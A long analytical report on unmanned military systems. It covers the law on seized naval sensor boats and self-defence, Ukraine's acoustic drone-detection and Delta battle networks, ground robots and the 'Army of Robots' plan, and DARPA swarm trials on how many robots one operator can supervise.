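Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity* notes that a ship does not have to be armed to count as a warship, but there is a dispute about whether its crew must be aboard. The US Navy's legal handbook takes the position that neither the commander nor the crew needs to be. The *Newport Manual*, a 2025 guide to the law of naval warfare, agrees, although it classes expendable boats packed with explosives as weapons.

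*From technology to law*, a study of sea drones, rejects the American reading. It traces the crew requirement to the abolition of privateering, the licensed raiding of enemy ships by private crews. States agreed to end the practice in 1856, and in 1907 they required any merchant ship converted into a warship to have a commander and a disciplined crew. The study accepts that an officer can command from shore, because the word "command" does not require the officer to be aboard. But it holds that a ship is "manned" only if people are aboard. It also concludes that a fully autonomous boat has no commander, because software cannot hold a commission.

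Article 29 does not say whether a warship's crew must be on board. If the crew requirement exists to hold people accountable for violence at sea, a sailor at a console in San Diego could meet it, because that sailor is under the same discipline as one on the bridge. But the states that drafted the definition knew only crews that sailed on their ships, and warship status gives a navy powers over other countries' ships, such as the power to seize pirates. These are good reasons not to let one state widen those powers by rewriting its own handbook.

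American naval lawyers have not always read the article so broadly. Kraska and Pedrozo, both professors at the US Naval War College, wrote in *China’s Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* (2016) that underwater drones are not "manned by a crew" and so are not warships. Other countries' practice gives little guidance. Australia classes remote and autonomous craft as "naval vessels", a wider category than warships, and Ukraine does not appear to have registered its attack boats as ships.

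### Immunity without warship status

The seizure of the Saildrones could be illegal even if they were not warships. Article 95 of the United Nations' *UNCLOS* gives warships on the high seas complete immunity from the jurisdiction of every state except their own. Article 96 gives the same immunity to ships "owned or operated by a State and used only on government non-commercial service". Another article extends both rules to exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast, where the coastal state controls fishing and minerals. This extension matters in the Gulf, which is too narrow to contain any high seas.

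Kraska and Pedrozo relied on Article 96 to argue that the glider was immune. Mark Valencia objected in The Diplomat that it may not have been a ship. Both sides cite the definition of a vessel in COLREGs, the collision rules, which covers every craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". Kraska and Pedrozo think this includes even expendable instruments, but Valencia takes "transportation" to mean carrying people, which a glider can't do.

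Valencia's reading would also exclude a crewless cargo ship, so it is probably too narrow. But if carrying its own sensors counts as transportation, every buoy would be a vessel. A more workable test is whether a person or software steers the craft from one place to another. A Saildrone passes easily, a drifting buoy fails, and a glider passes less clearly because it steers slowly and mostly under water. The table applies this test and the other conditions to three kinds of craft.

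| | Navy-owned USV run by sailors | Contractor-operated sensor boat | Drifting buoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a ship? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Does it belong to the armed forces and carry national marks? | Yes, if the Navy marks it | Doubtful if the company owns it | It may, but as equipment |
| Does a commissioned officer command it? | Yes, from shore or another ship | Only if an officer directs the company's pilots | No |
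| Does it have a disciplined crew? | Yes on the US reading, no if the crew must be aboard | No, its pilots are civilians | No |
| Is it a warship? | Disputed | No | No |
| Is it immune under Article 96? | Yes | Yes, if the state operates it and it does no commercial work | Not as a ship |

Immunity is hardest to establish when a contractor owns the boat. The Navy called the Saildrone in the Gulf "U.S. government property", which would satisfy the "owned" part of Article 96. If a company instead owned and ran the boat and the Navy only bought the pictures, the Navy could argue that it operates the boat because it decides where the boat goes. But if the company sold weather data from the same voyage to a shipping firm, the boat would no longer be used "only" on government service, and Iran would have a respectable argument that the boat had lost its immunity. The Navy can prevent this with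 a contract that gives it control of the boat's movements and bars the company from selling anything the boat collects on a naval task.

Craft piloted by government civilians are a simpler case. Gulf Coast Shipbuilding's *China seizes SSC drone* (2016) reported that civilian staff in Mississippi pilot the Navy's gliders. Even if remote pilots count as a crew, such a glider would not qualify as a warship unless they are under military discipline. It could still be immune under Article 96, because the state both owns and operates it. Even if Article 96 does not cover a buoy, a navy that finds it adrift has no right to keep it, because it still belongs to its owner.

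Valencia also objected that the glider was in the Philippines' economic zone, where marine scientific research requires Manila's consent. One US spokesman had described the data as scientific, while another official spoke of a military survey, which the United States thinks needs no consent. The objection has some force, but it would give the Philippines grounds for complaint, not entitle China to take the glider.

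### Hostile act and hostile intent

Immunity makes a seizure unlawful, but the standing rules of engagement govern how a nearby American captain may respond. These rules apply in both peacetime and war, and they allow a unit to defend itself in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that its authorities have designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of them.

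Both definitions also cover force, or the threat of it, used to impede a US mission. Kraska and Pedrozo relied on this in 2016 when they urged Washington to warn China that it would treat further interference with survey ships as a hostile act. On that reading, towing away a surveillance boat could easily qualify, since it ends the boat's mission. The Pentagon was more cautious. In its statement on the glider's return, it called the seizure unlawful and unprofessional but did not use the words "hostile act". The Navy did not use them in its two statements on the Saildrones either.

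International law may permit force in fewer circumstances than a navy's rules of engagement do. The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself against an "armed attack", and the International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force. The United States, however, has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. A US captain could therefore follow the rules of engagement and still fire when the court would say he had no right to.

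### May a crew fire to protect an empty boat?

The case for using force depends on five premises:

1. The boat belongs to the United States and is operating lawfully.
2. Taking it is a hostile act.
3. A captain may defend an unmanned boat as well as his own ship.
4. Nothing short of force will stop the seizure or recover the boat (necessity).
5. The captain uses no more force than that requires (proportionality).

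If all five conditions hold, the crew may use force. In 2022, it was fairly clear who owned the boats and that they were operating lawfully. Even if a boat had drifted into a shipping lane, a passing ship could have moved it aside and told the Americans where it was.

It is less clear that a seizure involves force. Sailors who board a crewed ship have to overpower or threaten the crew, whereas the Shahid Baziar only had to attach a line to the unmanned boat. The American rules might still treat this as a hostile act because it ended the boat's mission, but a court could see it as theft. Before a captain sails, his superiors should tell him whether the boat counts as part of US forces or only as property, because property has to be on their list of items designated for protection.

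Firing in 2022 would have been hardest to justify on grounds of necessity, because all three boats came back without it. The captains could not know that beforehand, but the captain of the Nitze had time to find out whether force was needed. The Jamaran was in the southern Red Sea, well over 1,000 nautical miles from an Iranian port, or almost three days' sailing at 15 knots. Waiting also gave Iran's headquarters time to intervene. The Iran Primer reports that General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, said in 2021 that the Guards' provocations were often the work of local commanders.

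The captain of the Thunderbolt had less time. At a towing speed of 5 knots, a ship covers 40 nautical miles in eight hours. From many places in the Gulf, that would be enough to reach Iran's territorial waters, where an American warship has no right to chase it. He could still have tried other measures before firing, such as blocking the Shahid Baziar's path or cutting the towline.

Even a peaceful recovery became harder once the boats were on the Jamaran's deck. The Jamaran was a warship with complete immunity under Article 95, so American sailors could not lawfully board it to take the boats back, except in self-defence. A captain's case for using force may also weaken as he waits, because stopping a theft in progress looks more like defence than raiding a frigate to recover stolen property.

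The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* confirms that force used in self-defence must be proportionate as well as necessary. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks that destroyed Iranian oil platforms after a mine badly damaged the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts in 1988. It held that the attacks were not a proportionate response to the mining of one warship that had neither sunk nor lost any of its crew. A 23-foot sensor boat is worth much less than a frigate, so killing sailors to keep one would be very hard to justify.

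Defenders of a firmer response can argue that proportionality depends on how much force is needed to stop the attack, not on the price of the boat compared with the lives of the thieves, so gunfire is proportionate if nothing less will work. They can add that a navy that never fires to protect an unmanned boat encourages other navies to seize the rest of its fleet. They are right about the legal test, but their argument makes it too permissive for boats that a navy chose because it could tolerate losing them. Self-defence also justifies force only to stop the current theft, not to deter future ones.

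US crews have been quicker to fire when their own lives were at risk. The Iran Primer lists two times in spring 2021 when they fired warning shots at Iranian fast boats, once after the boats came within 68 yards of a patrol ship. No one opened fire during either seizure the following year. The comparison isn't exact, because a fast boat closing on a ship may be about to ram it or blow up, and a support ship with a tow line doesn't pose that threat.

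Blocking the thief's path, cutting the tow line and firing warning shots seem defensible. Fire that is likely to kill seems defensible only when the craft carries something that would endanger other people if an enemy captured it, such as explosives or the codes that control other boats. A navy can therefore spare its captains the decision of whether to fire at people by keeping such things off sensor boats, or by installing software that erases the codes when a stranger comes aboard.

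### Can the boat defend itself?

The American rules give the right of self-defence to the commander of a unit. An unmanned boat has no life to protect and no rights, so firing a gun from it would defend the interests of whoever sent it. A remote operator who fires the gun must satisfy the same five premises as a captain at the scene, probably with a poorer view. The operator is also in no danger, so the need to decide in a split second, which often excuses a mistaken shot in self-defence, is a much weaker excuse.

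A gun that fired automatically would have to recognise a hostile act by itself. Somebody approaching the boat with a rope might be a thief, a fisherman whose net has caught on the keel, or a sailor who believes it is adrift. Shooting the fisherman would be far worse than losing the boat. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons exempts from senior review supervised systems that defend unmanned vessels, but only if they engage "materiel" targets. The exemption makes sense for an incoming missile, but a dinghy with people in it should not count as materiel.

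Defences that hurt nobody raise fewer problems. A boat can sound an alarm, broadcast its owner's name in several languages, send live video to its operator, or speed away if it has an engine. It could also sink itself, although the software would have to verify that nobody had climbed aboard. A recorded warning that the boat is US government property would at least make it harder for anyone who seized it to claim that it looked abandoned.

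### Does losing an empty craft lead to less retaliation?

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested whether retaliation for a downed aircraft depends on whether it had a crew. Teams of players with national-security experience managed an invented crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. Some teams lost a crewed aircraft and others a drone, but the scenario was otherwise the same, so a consistent difference in their responses would point to the crew as the cause. The teams that lost a drone retaliated less.

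Wargames have an advantage over surveys because the players have to argue with each other before they act, as officials do. But each team produces only one decision, so the samples are small. Suppose 7 of 10 teams retaliate for the loss of a crewed aircraft and 3 of 10 for the loss of a drone. If the crew made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about 18% of the time. Players also know that nobody will really die, which could make them bolder or more careless than a president would be.

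Actual decisions also suggest that leaders react less strongly to losing an unmanned system than they would to losing a crew. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. When China took the glider in 2016, Trump, then president-elect, wrote that China should keep it.

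A seizure at sea can last for hours, with armed crews close together and a junior officer on either side able to start shooting, whereas a missile destroys an aircraft in seconds and the government decides afterwards how to respond. A seized vessel also survives, so the side that took it can study it or display it on television, and the owner can still fight to recover it. A 40-metre ship such as Seahawk may also matter more to its owner than a small sensor boat.

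Restraint after each loss could also encourage more seizures. Suppose an opponent would seize one crewed vessel over ten years, with a 20% chance that the incident leads to shooting. If the fleet uses unmanned vessels instead, the opponent might seize ten, each with a 3% chance of leading to shooting. The chance of at least one shooting is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Lin-Greenberg's result can therefore hold for each incident even if unmanned fleets lead to more fighting overall.

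US forces responded to an Iranian attempt to seize a Saildrone in 2022 with only radio calls and close escort, but they destroyed two Iranian boats over another attempt in September 2026. Neither Saildrone had a crew, but the two countries had gone to war between the incidents. In an armed conflict, a navy may attack the enemy's military vessels whatever they are doing, so the Americans would not have needed to show that taking a Saildrone was a hostile act. If a ceasefire had already ended the conflict, they would have needed to establish all five premises, including that only force would have saved the drone.

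## Ukraine's acoustic sensors, shared battle picture and ground robots

In the winter of 2022 the Ukrainian group Sky Fortress began installing acoustic sensors that cost about $500 each. They were cheap enough that losing dozens was acceptable, whereas the US Navy sent two destroyers that year to recover two sensor boats from an Iranian frigate. Petrov's *Ukraine conflict* describes each sensor as a flat box about 30 centimetres square with an ordinary Android phone inside, which recorded continuously and went online through local mobile networks.

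UNITED24 Media, which promotes Ukraine's war effort, reports in *Sky Fortress* that the engineers first wanted to find cruise missiles flying too low for radar. Their main target soon became the Shahed-136, an Iranian-designed drone that has a noisy propeller and explodes on impact. Russia calls its own version the Geran-2. A smaller network, Zvook, works separately and covers about 5% of the country. The phone company Kyivstar puts Zvook's sensors on its towers for free, maintains them and carries their data, according to Online.UA's *Ukraine has adopted a new strategy to protect the sky*.

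### From engine noise to a gun crew

Each blade of a propeller makes a pulse of sound with each turn. A two-bladed propeller turning at an illustrative 6,000 revolutions a minute makes 200 pulses a second, which gives a tone at 200 hertz and weaker ones at 400, 600 and so on. Wind doesn't produce this pattern, but a truck engine produces a similar one, so the software has to learn from recordings how to distinguish engines from propellers.

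In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) describe drone-detection software they developed with Zvook. The software converts nine seconds of sound into a picture showing how loud each frequency is at each moment. It then suppresses steady noise such as wind, and a neural network sorts the picture into a class such as drone, helicopter, jet or background.

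A single acoustic sensor cannot locate a drone precisely, as *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) notes. Several sensors can do so by comparing when the same sound reaches them. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second, so if it reaches station A five seconds before station B, the drone was 1,700 metres closer to A:

$$d_B - d_A = c\,\Delta t = 340 \times 5 = 1{,}700 \text{ metres}$$

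The positions that fit this difference form a curve on the map. A third station gives a second curve, and the drone is where the two cross. The stations' clocks must agree closely, because a half-second error changes the difference by 170 metres.

A station with several microphones can also measure the direction of a sound, and bearings from two such stations give a position. Zvook's developers were building a four-microphone version accurate to about 5°, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*. At 5 kilometres, a 5° error shifts the drone's estimated position about 440 metres to one side.

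Sky Fortress had 14,000 sensors by June 2025. If they were spread evenly over Ukraine's roughly 600,000 square kilometres, and each could detect a drone 5 kilometres away (the range Militarnyi gives for Zvook), an average spot would be within range of 1.8 sensors. That is too few to compare the sound's arrival times at three stations. In many places the network probably relies on the order in which single stations react, as the US Border Patrol does with its strings of buried sensors. UNITED24 Media reports that NATO has agreed to pay for 15,000 more sensors, though some will replace the oldest ones.

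The detections go to Virazh, Ukraine's national air-defence command network, and crews receive them combined with radar data. According to *Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), a US Army colonel's article on air defence, staff in an operations centre then work out where the drone will pass and send several pickup trucks with machine guns to that stretch of its route. The crews have to find the drone themselves, often at night, with searchlights or thermal sights. One team told The Kyiv Independent that it has five or six seconds to find, target and destroy a low-flying drone.

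A person therefore sees the target before firing, whereas the bomber crews over Laos usually could not see theirs. But five seconds in the dark is very little time to recognize that a drone is Ukrainian.

### Where the figures come from

The network's best-known result comes from General James Hecker, then commander of US air forces in Europe. He said in July 2024 that the network had detected about 84 drones about three months earlier and that Ukrainian forces had shot down all but four, according to TWZ's *Ukraine’s Acoustic Drone Detection Network Eyed By U.S. As Low-Cost Air Defense Option*. He also said the network had about 9,500 sensors, each costing $400 to $500, and that a person could learn to shoot down the drones in six hours.

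Hecker was well placed to know, and American forces had tested the sensors at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, but his account covers only one attack. It does not separate the drones that gun crews hit from those that missiles or other defences brought down, and it omits any drones the sensors missed.

*Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), from NATO's assistance and training command for Ukraine (NSATU), gives the same result but adds no confirmation, because it relies on press reports and its writers had help from an AI tool. It also credits Sky Fortress with 14,000 sensors while calling for an expansion to 12,500, so the writers seem to have mixed reports from different years.

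*Russian Shahed loitering munitions fight escalating 'sword and shield' battle*, by Fiorenza, attributes the figure of 14,000 sensors to Alexey Boyarski, a Leiden University physicist who spoke at a London conference in 2025. UNITED24 Media gives the same number and a unit cost of $400 to $1,000, which puts the total for the sensors alone at $5.6 million to $14 million. It also reports that Ukraine tracks 20% of incoming targets by sound alone, but does not say who measured this.

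Davis says the software has a false-positive rate of zero, and he treats Zvook and Sky Fortress as one system. Militarnyi reports that Marian Sulym, the sergeant who runs Zvook, puts its rate at about 1.6%. Sulym's figure is more believable, but its meaning depends on what he counted. He presumably meant that 1.6% of alerts are false, which crews would rarely notice. If the software wrongly flagged 1.6% of all nine-second clips, each microphone would raise about 150 false alarms a day, and the network would be useless.

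The best published test concerns small drones near the front, which are a different problem from Shaheds. Vilhurin and colleagues trained their software on recordings from field tests and tuned it on winter recordings, where it detected 97% of the clips that contained a small drone. They then tested it on spring recordings from combat zones absent from the earlier data. It detected 74%, compared with 60% for Zvook's existing software, and about 7% of its alarms were false. All three researchers have ties to Zvook, but they published the drop in performance. That drop is a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure given without a season and a place.

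Lithuania may provide a more independent test of Sky Fortress. Its defence ministry began trials in October 2026 to see how well the system detects and identifies low-flying drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Lithuania tests Ukraine-made SkyFortress system for detecting low-flying drones*. *A closer look at Lithuania’s Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Cazalet, 2026) links the deployment to repeated Russian drone incursions.

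### Higher and faster drones

Russia changed the sound of its drones, but Davis says this reduced the software's accuracy by only 3% until the developers retrained it. Flying the drones higher worked better. Taran, who runs a Ukrainian school for drone operators, says Shaheds flew at 100 to 300 metres in 2022 and 2023 but now mostly attack from 2 to 3 kilometres up, out of reach of machine guns. Taran also says military leaders report that the effectiveness of mobile teams outside cities has fallen to around 40%.

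Faster drones are the newer problem for acoustic sensors. Ukraine's military intelligence estimated that by August 2026 Russia was making more jet-powered attack drones than propeller-driven Geran-2s, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Sound from 5 kilometres away takes about 15 seconds to arrive, and Zvook's alerts take up to 12 more seconds to appear on a screen. The table shows how far each drone flies at top speed in those 27 seconds, and how much warning a crew 50 kilometres down its route would have.

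| Drone | Top speed | Distance flown before the alert appears | Time to fly 50 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 (propeller) | 185 km/h | 1.4 km | 16 minutes |
| Geran-4 (jet) | 500 km/h | 3.8 km | 6 minutes |
| Geran-5 (jet) | 600 km/h | 4.5 km | 5 minutes |

A Geran-5 flying straight at a sensor would be almost overhead by the time anyone saw the alert. The sensors could still warn people further along the route, but a truck crew would have little time to drive anywhere.

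### Delta and the people who feed it

Zvook's alerts also go to Delta, the software that shows Ukrainian units a common map of the battle. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It now takes in reports from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare equipment and allied intelligence. Civilians contribute through eVorog, a government chatbot for reporting Russian troops and equipment. Units also use Delta to exchange messages, track whose drone is where, and stream drone video, which AI helps to analyse.

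CSIS lists these inputs but does not say who may enter, confirm or delete a target, and Ukraine does not appear to have published those permissions. That is understandable in wartime, since publishing them would help an infiltrator, but it means outsiders cannot judge how well changes to the map are controlled.

Some of the checks are public. eVorog users log in through Diia, the government's identity app, which discourages false reports and makes them traceable. Delta users receive the nine-second recording with each Zvook alert and can listen to it themselves. A rival acoustic system, FENEK, lets operators listen live to any sensor, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles*. Listening is an easy and sensible check on the software's classification, but it can't confirm the position and may not reveal whose drone it is, because Ukraine also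 flies long-range drones with piston engines.

Outdated reports are a separate risk. A villager might report a tank at a crossroads at noon, but by 12:40 the tank could have left and an ambulance could have stopped there. A drone pilot sent to the crossroads would see the ambulance on camera, but an artillery crew firing at the map position would not. Delta can limit this risk if every report expires unless someone renews it, and if one named person is responsible for deleting it when it is wrong.

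According to CSIS, US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta joins every Ukrainian drone, sensor and "shooting platform" in one network. If he is right, everyone on the network can act quickly on a report, whether or not it is accurate.

### Do civilians who report by phone take part in the fighting?

The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 *Interpretive Guidance* proposed three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. It must also be specifically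 designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. This last test depends on the purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind.

On one view, eVorog users meet all three. A woman who sends the army the position of a Russian gun is doing a military scout's job, and Ukrainian artillery may fire on the gun minutes later. On the opposing view, she only passes on information. She does not choose the target or know whether anyone will act, and analysts may combine her message with others or ignore it. Treating every such message as fighting would also expose a very large number of people to attack, since almost everyone carries a phone.

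Whether a civilian who reports what she sees is taking a direct part in hostilities probably depends on how the report is used. If she is on the line correcting artillery fire, she is taking a direct part. If she mentions a convoy that passed yesterday, the link to any later strike is too loose. Most reports fall between these cases, and she usually can't know how closely hers is linked to a strike.

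Warnings about incoming drones are easier to justify. Volunteers share them on the messaging service Telegram, mainly to get people into shelters. The Red Cross guidance also excludes acts that defend people against an unlawful attack, such as a Shahed heading for a block of flats. The exclusion does not apply if the Shahed is heading for an ammunition depot, which is a lawful target, but a person watching from a balcony cannot tell where it is going.

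Even a civilian who takes part in hostilities loses protection only while doing so. Sending a message takes seconds, so a soldier who shoots her an hour later has attacked a protected civilian. In practice, her greater danger is probably arrest. If Russian troops find the message on her phone, they may prosecute her, and she would lack a captured soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war. A government that invites civilians to report should explain this risk and help them erase the evidence.

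Kyivstar's towers raise a similar problem, because a tower that carries a military sensor can become a lawful target. An attacker would still have to weigh the harm to everyone who relies on the tower for phone calls, including calls for an ambulance.

### Ground robots at the front

Small attack drones have made it extremely dangerous to drive supplies to the front or bring the wounded back, so Ukrainian units increasingly send unmanned ground vehicles. The Defence Ministry counted more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January, according to Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026). The year's total had reached about 112,000 by early September, according to official data cited in NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment, Ukraine Launches 'Army Of Robots'* (2026).

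These are the most reliable figures on the robots, and they show that robot use has become routine. But the ministry counts missions, just as the US Air Force counted trucks in Laos. The number of robots that reached their destination and the number of wounded who survived the trip would better measure how well the robots work.

Observation and combat are less well documented. *War's next tech leap* (Mukhina, 2026) shows a robot fitted with a machine-gun turret and day and thermal cameras, a type that one Ukrainian commander's units began using in 2024. The operator controls it by tablet from a dugout, sometimes hundreds of metres away, so the robot can watch a position at night and defend it without exposing a gunner. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that troops also have four-wheeled robots called Hyenas, which carry explosives up to a Russian dugout, and that similar models have captured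 prisoners.

Units have publicised assaults using only robots, but soldiers still had to go in afterwards to occupy and secure the position, according to The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative*.

Military Times reports that a person almost always steers each robot, usually over the satellite internet service Starlink. That implies at least one operator per moving robot, which is far fewer robots per operator than DARPA has tried in its swarm trials. A typical strike by one small aerial drone needs even more people, three to six by CSIS's count, including the pilot, an engineer and the commander who decides whether to attack.

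Assigning one operator to each robot is good for oversight but requires many soldiers. If each of August's missions took an operator four hours (a guess), the total was 100,000 hours, or about 400 people working an eight-hour shift every day of the month.

### When the link fails

CSIS warns that most unmanned systems become useless once jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator. Unlike an aerial drone, a ground robot does not fall when it loses the link. Starlink makes local jamming harder because the signal comes from above, but it also lets a private American company cut the connection.

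Ukraine does not appear to have published a standard for what its ground robots should do when this happens. The best choice depends on the load. A robot carrying ammunition can stop, and the unit loses some supplies if a Russian drone finds it. A robot carrying a wounded soldier should probably drive back the way it came, because waiting in the open could kill him. An armed turret should hold its fire, which leaves the position undefended unless soldiers are close enough to take over. Israel's remotely controlled guns had the same weakness when Hamas attacked the cameras at the Gaza fence.

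A Hyena should neither drive on nor explode while its operator cannot see the target. The men in the dugout may have put up their hands since the operator last saw them, and the law forbids attacking anyone who surrenders. Only the person watching the camera can notice a surrender and call off the attack.

### Does building under fire weaken oversight?

Delta grew one application at a time, in response to soldiers' requests. CSIS thinks this is why it works, and contrasts it with American programmes that begin with a grand concept and take years to reach users. The approach also helps to find errors, because soldiers whose lives depend on a map will complain when it is wrong. The acoustic developers could retrain their software after Russian drones had passed overhead only a few times, whereas a formal test programme might have taken a year to do the same.

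Nobody outside the project has to approve a change before it goes live, and most of the performance figures come from the people who build or run the systems. The first Additional Protocol requires Ukraine to review new weapons for legality, but a workshop that modifies its robots every month could easily make changes faster than lawyers can review them. CSIS wants systematic evaluation of such AI and proposes that governments treat targeting software as a weapon.

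Soldiers report faults that hurt them, such as a missed drone or a robot that drives into a ditch. If a wrong mark on the map leads to a strike on a farmhouse behind Russian lines, the family there cannot report the error, and the crew that fired may never learn of it. Development at the front therefore probably improves oversight of faults that harm soldiers but does little about errors that harm civilians. An outside team could help with these by tracing a random sample of each month's strikes back to the reports that started them, which would not slow the developers down.

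### Plans for an "Army of Robots"

Mykhailo Fedorov built up Ukraine's drone industry as a minister until President Zelensky dismissed him in July 2026. On 26 September, he announced an "Army of Robots". He wants to bring together engineers, start-ups and investors to develop robots that replace infantry. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots*, reports a target price of $10,000 to $20,000 per robot and a need for tens of thousands of them. According to The Indian Express, Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and robots to assault a position without infantry within a year.

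This timetable looks optimistic. Ukrainian forces do not yet use humanoid robots in combat. Fedorov says there is no time for research, so he will start by investing in companies whose weapons have already had some testing. CSIS believes nobody has yet fielded a machine that can do the whole job alone, although it calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous.

The project is unclear about human control. It calls for "full autonomy" on its website, but the narrator of its launch video says that people control the robots from a safe distance. Ukraine does not appear to have a published rule requiring a person to approve each attack. Commanders make that decision today as a matter of practice, but there will be strong pressure to drop this practice, because tens of thousands of robots with one operator each would need tens of thousands of operators.

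Fedorov now works in the private sector. His project is to include a venture fund and its own arms companies, and it will test products with troops at the front. The people who judge whether a robot is ready may therefore own shares in the company that makes it. The army can guard against this by running the trials itself and by deciding, before the first trial, who must approve a shot.

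## How many robots one person can supervise: the DARPA swarm trials

In Ukraine, one person usually steers each ground robot. An army that wants a hundred robots watching a town can rarely spare a hundred operators, so engineers have tried to work out how many robots one person can supervise.

### The standard estimate

Engineers call this number fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level (neglect time, NT), and on how long the operator then needs to deal with it (interaction time, IT). Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, trace the measure to a 2003 proposal by Olsen and Goodrich. In its simplest form it is

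$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a robot can search streets for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help. During those ten minutes the operator has time to help 20 others, so one person can supervise N = 600/30 + 1 = 21 robots.

That works only if the robots call for help one after another, without overlapping. A refinement adds the time a robot waits for attention (WT) to each intervention:

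$$N = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each robot waits 30 seconds, N falls to 600/60 + 1 = 11.

If 21 robots are deployed and need help at random times, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the other 20 will need help while the operator spends 30 seconds on the first. If interventions vary in length but average 30 seconds, a standard queueing calculation gives a mean wait of about 95 seconds with 21 robots and 23 seconds with 11. Waits are longer when a common cause affects many robots. For example, if a jammer stops all 21 at once, the last one waits ten minutes.

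Neglect time also changes with the surroundings. If the robots enter a crowded street and each needs help after one minute instead of ten, the limit given by the simple formula falls from 21 robots to 3. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limit depends so much on the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour that a universal number is impractical. Robots that must cooperate closely are especially demanding. In an example that Taranta and colleagues repeat, two robots push the corners of a box, and the operator must keep switching between them to hold it straight.

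How much oversight a robot needs depends largely on what counts as acceptable performance. A sensor boat may hold its position behind a vessel perfectly for ten minutes, and so seem safe to neglect, even though it is following the wrong vessel.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA tried far larger numbers in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which planned for teams of up to 250 small air and ground robots in city fighting. Two industrial teams took their robots to mock towns where the US Army trains. At the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, a Northrop Grumman team had one user control 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

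The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, also measured the strain on its commanders. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports data on two commanders over twelve shifts. The commander stood in a cinder-block building with no direct view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them as symbols on a model of the town.

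Some of the hundred robots were simulated. On 16 November the commander had 91 real ones, of which 74 set out in the first 35 minutes. The total reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated robots. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the central software and passed on instructions, so the ratio of one commander to a hundred robots is a poor guide to how many soldiers such a swarm would need.

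Adams compared the commander's job to that of a quarterback in American football, who picks a "play" and makes small adjustments, according to engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024). If the commander ordered surveillance of a building, for example, the software chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own path. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, and the commander started each phase with a signal. On 16 November the opening plan contained eight such orders for the whole fleet. For the fan-out formula, the commander was therefore supervising closer to eight groups than to 91 robots.

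*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET interface. The user draws on a touchscreen how the swarm should spread out, and the robots arrange themselves to match. Drawing the pattern takes the same effort for ten robots as for a hundred.

### How hard the commanders worked

Every five seconds, software turned measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise into a workload score from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues counted scores of 60 or more as overload, which made up 377 of the 12,181 usable scores, or 3.1%. They report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the normal scores alone. They conclude emphatically that one person can supervise a robot swarm.

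The 12,181 scores came from only two people, both of whom had helped build the system, so they are weaker evidence than their number might suggest. The team could not fit an eye tracker under the headset, so it never measured visual workload, probably the heaviest burden for someone watching a hundred symbols. Instead, it used a constant, the average from a model of a person supervising one aircraft, which can't show when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values around the average.

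The overall percentage also hides large differences between shifts.

| Shift in November 2021 | Robots available | Commanders | Scores showing overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 1 | 9.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 91 real, 30 simulated | 1 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated | 1 | 6.1% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 real | 1 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 simulated | 2 (one measured) | 0% |

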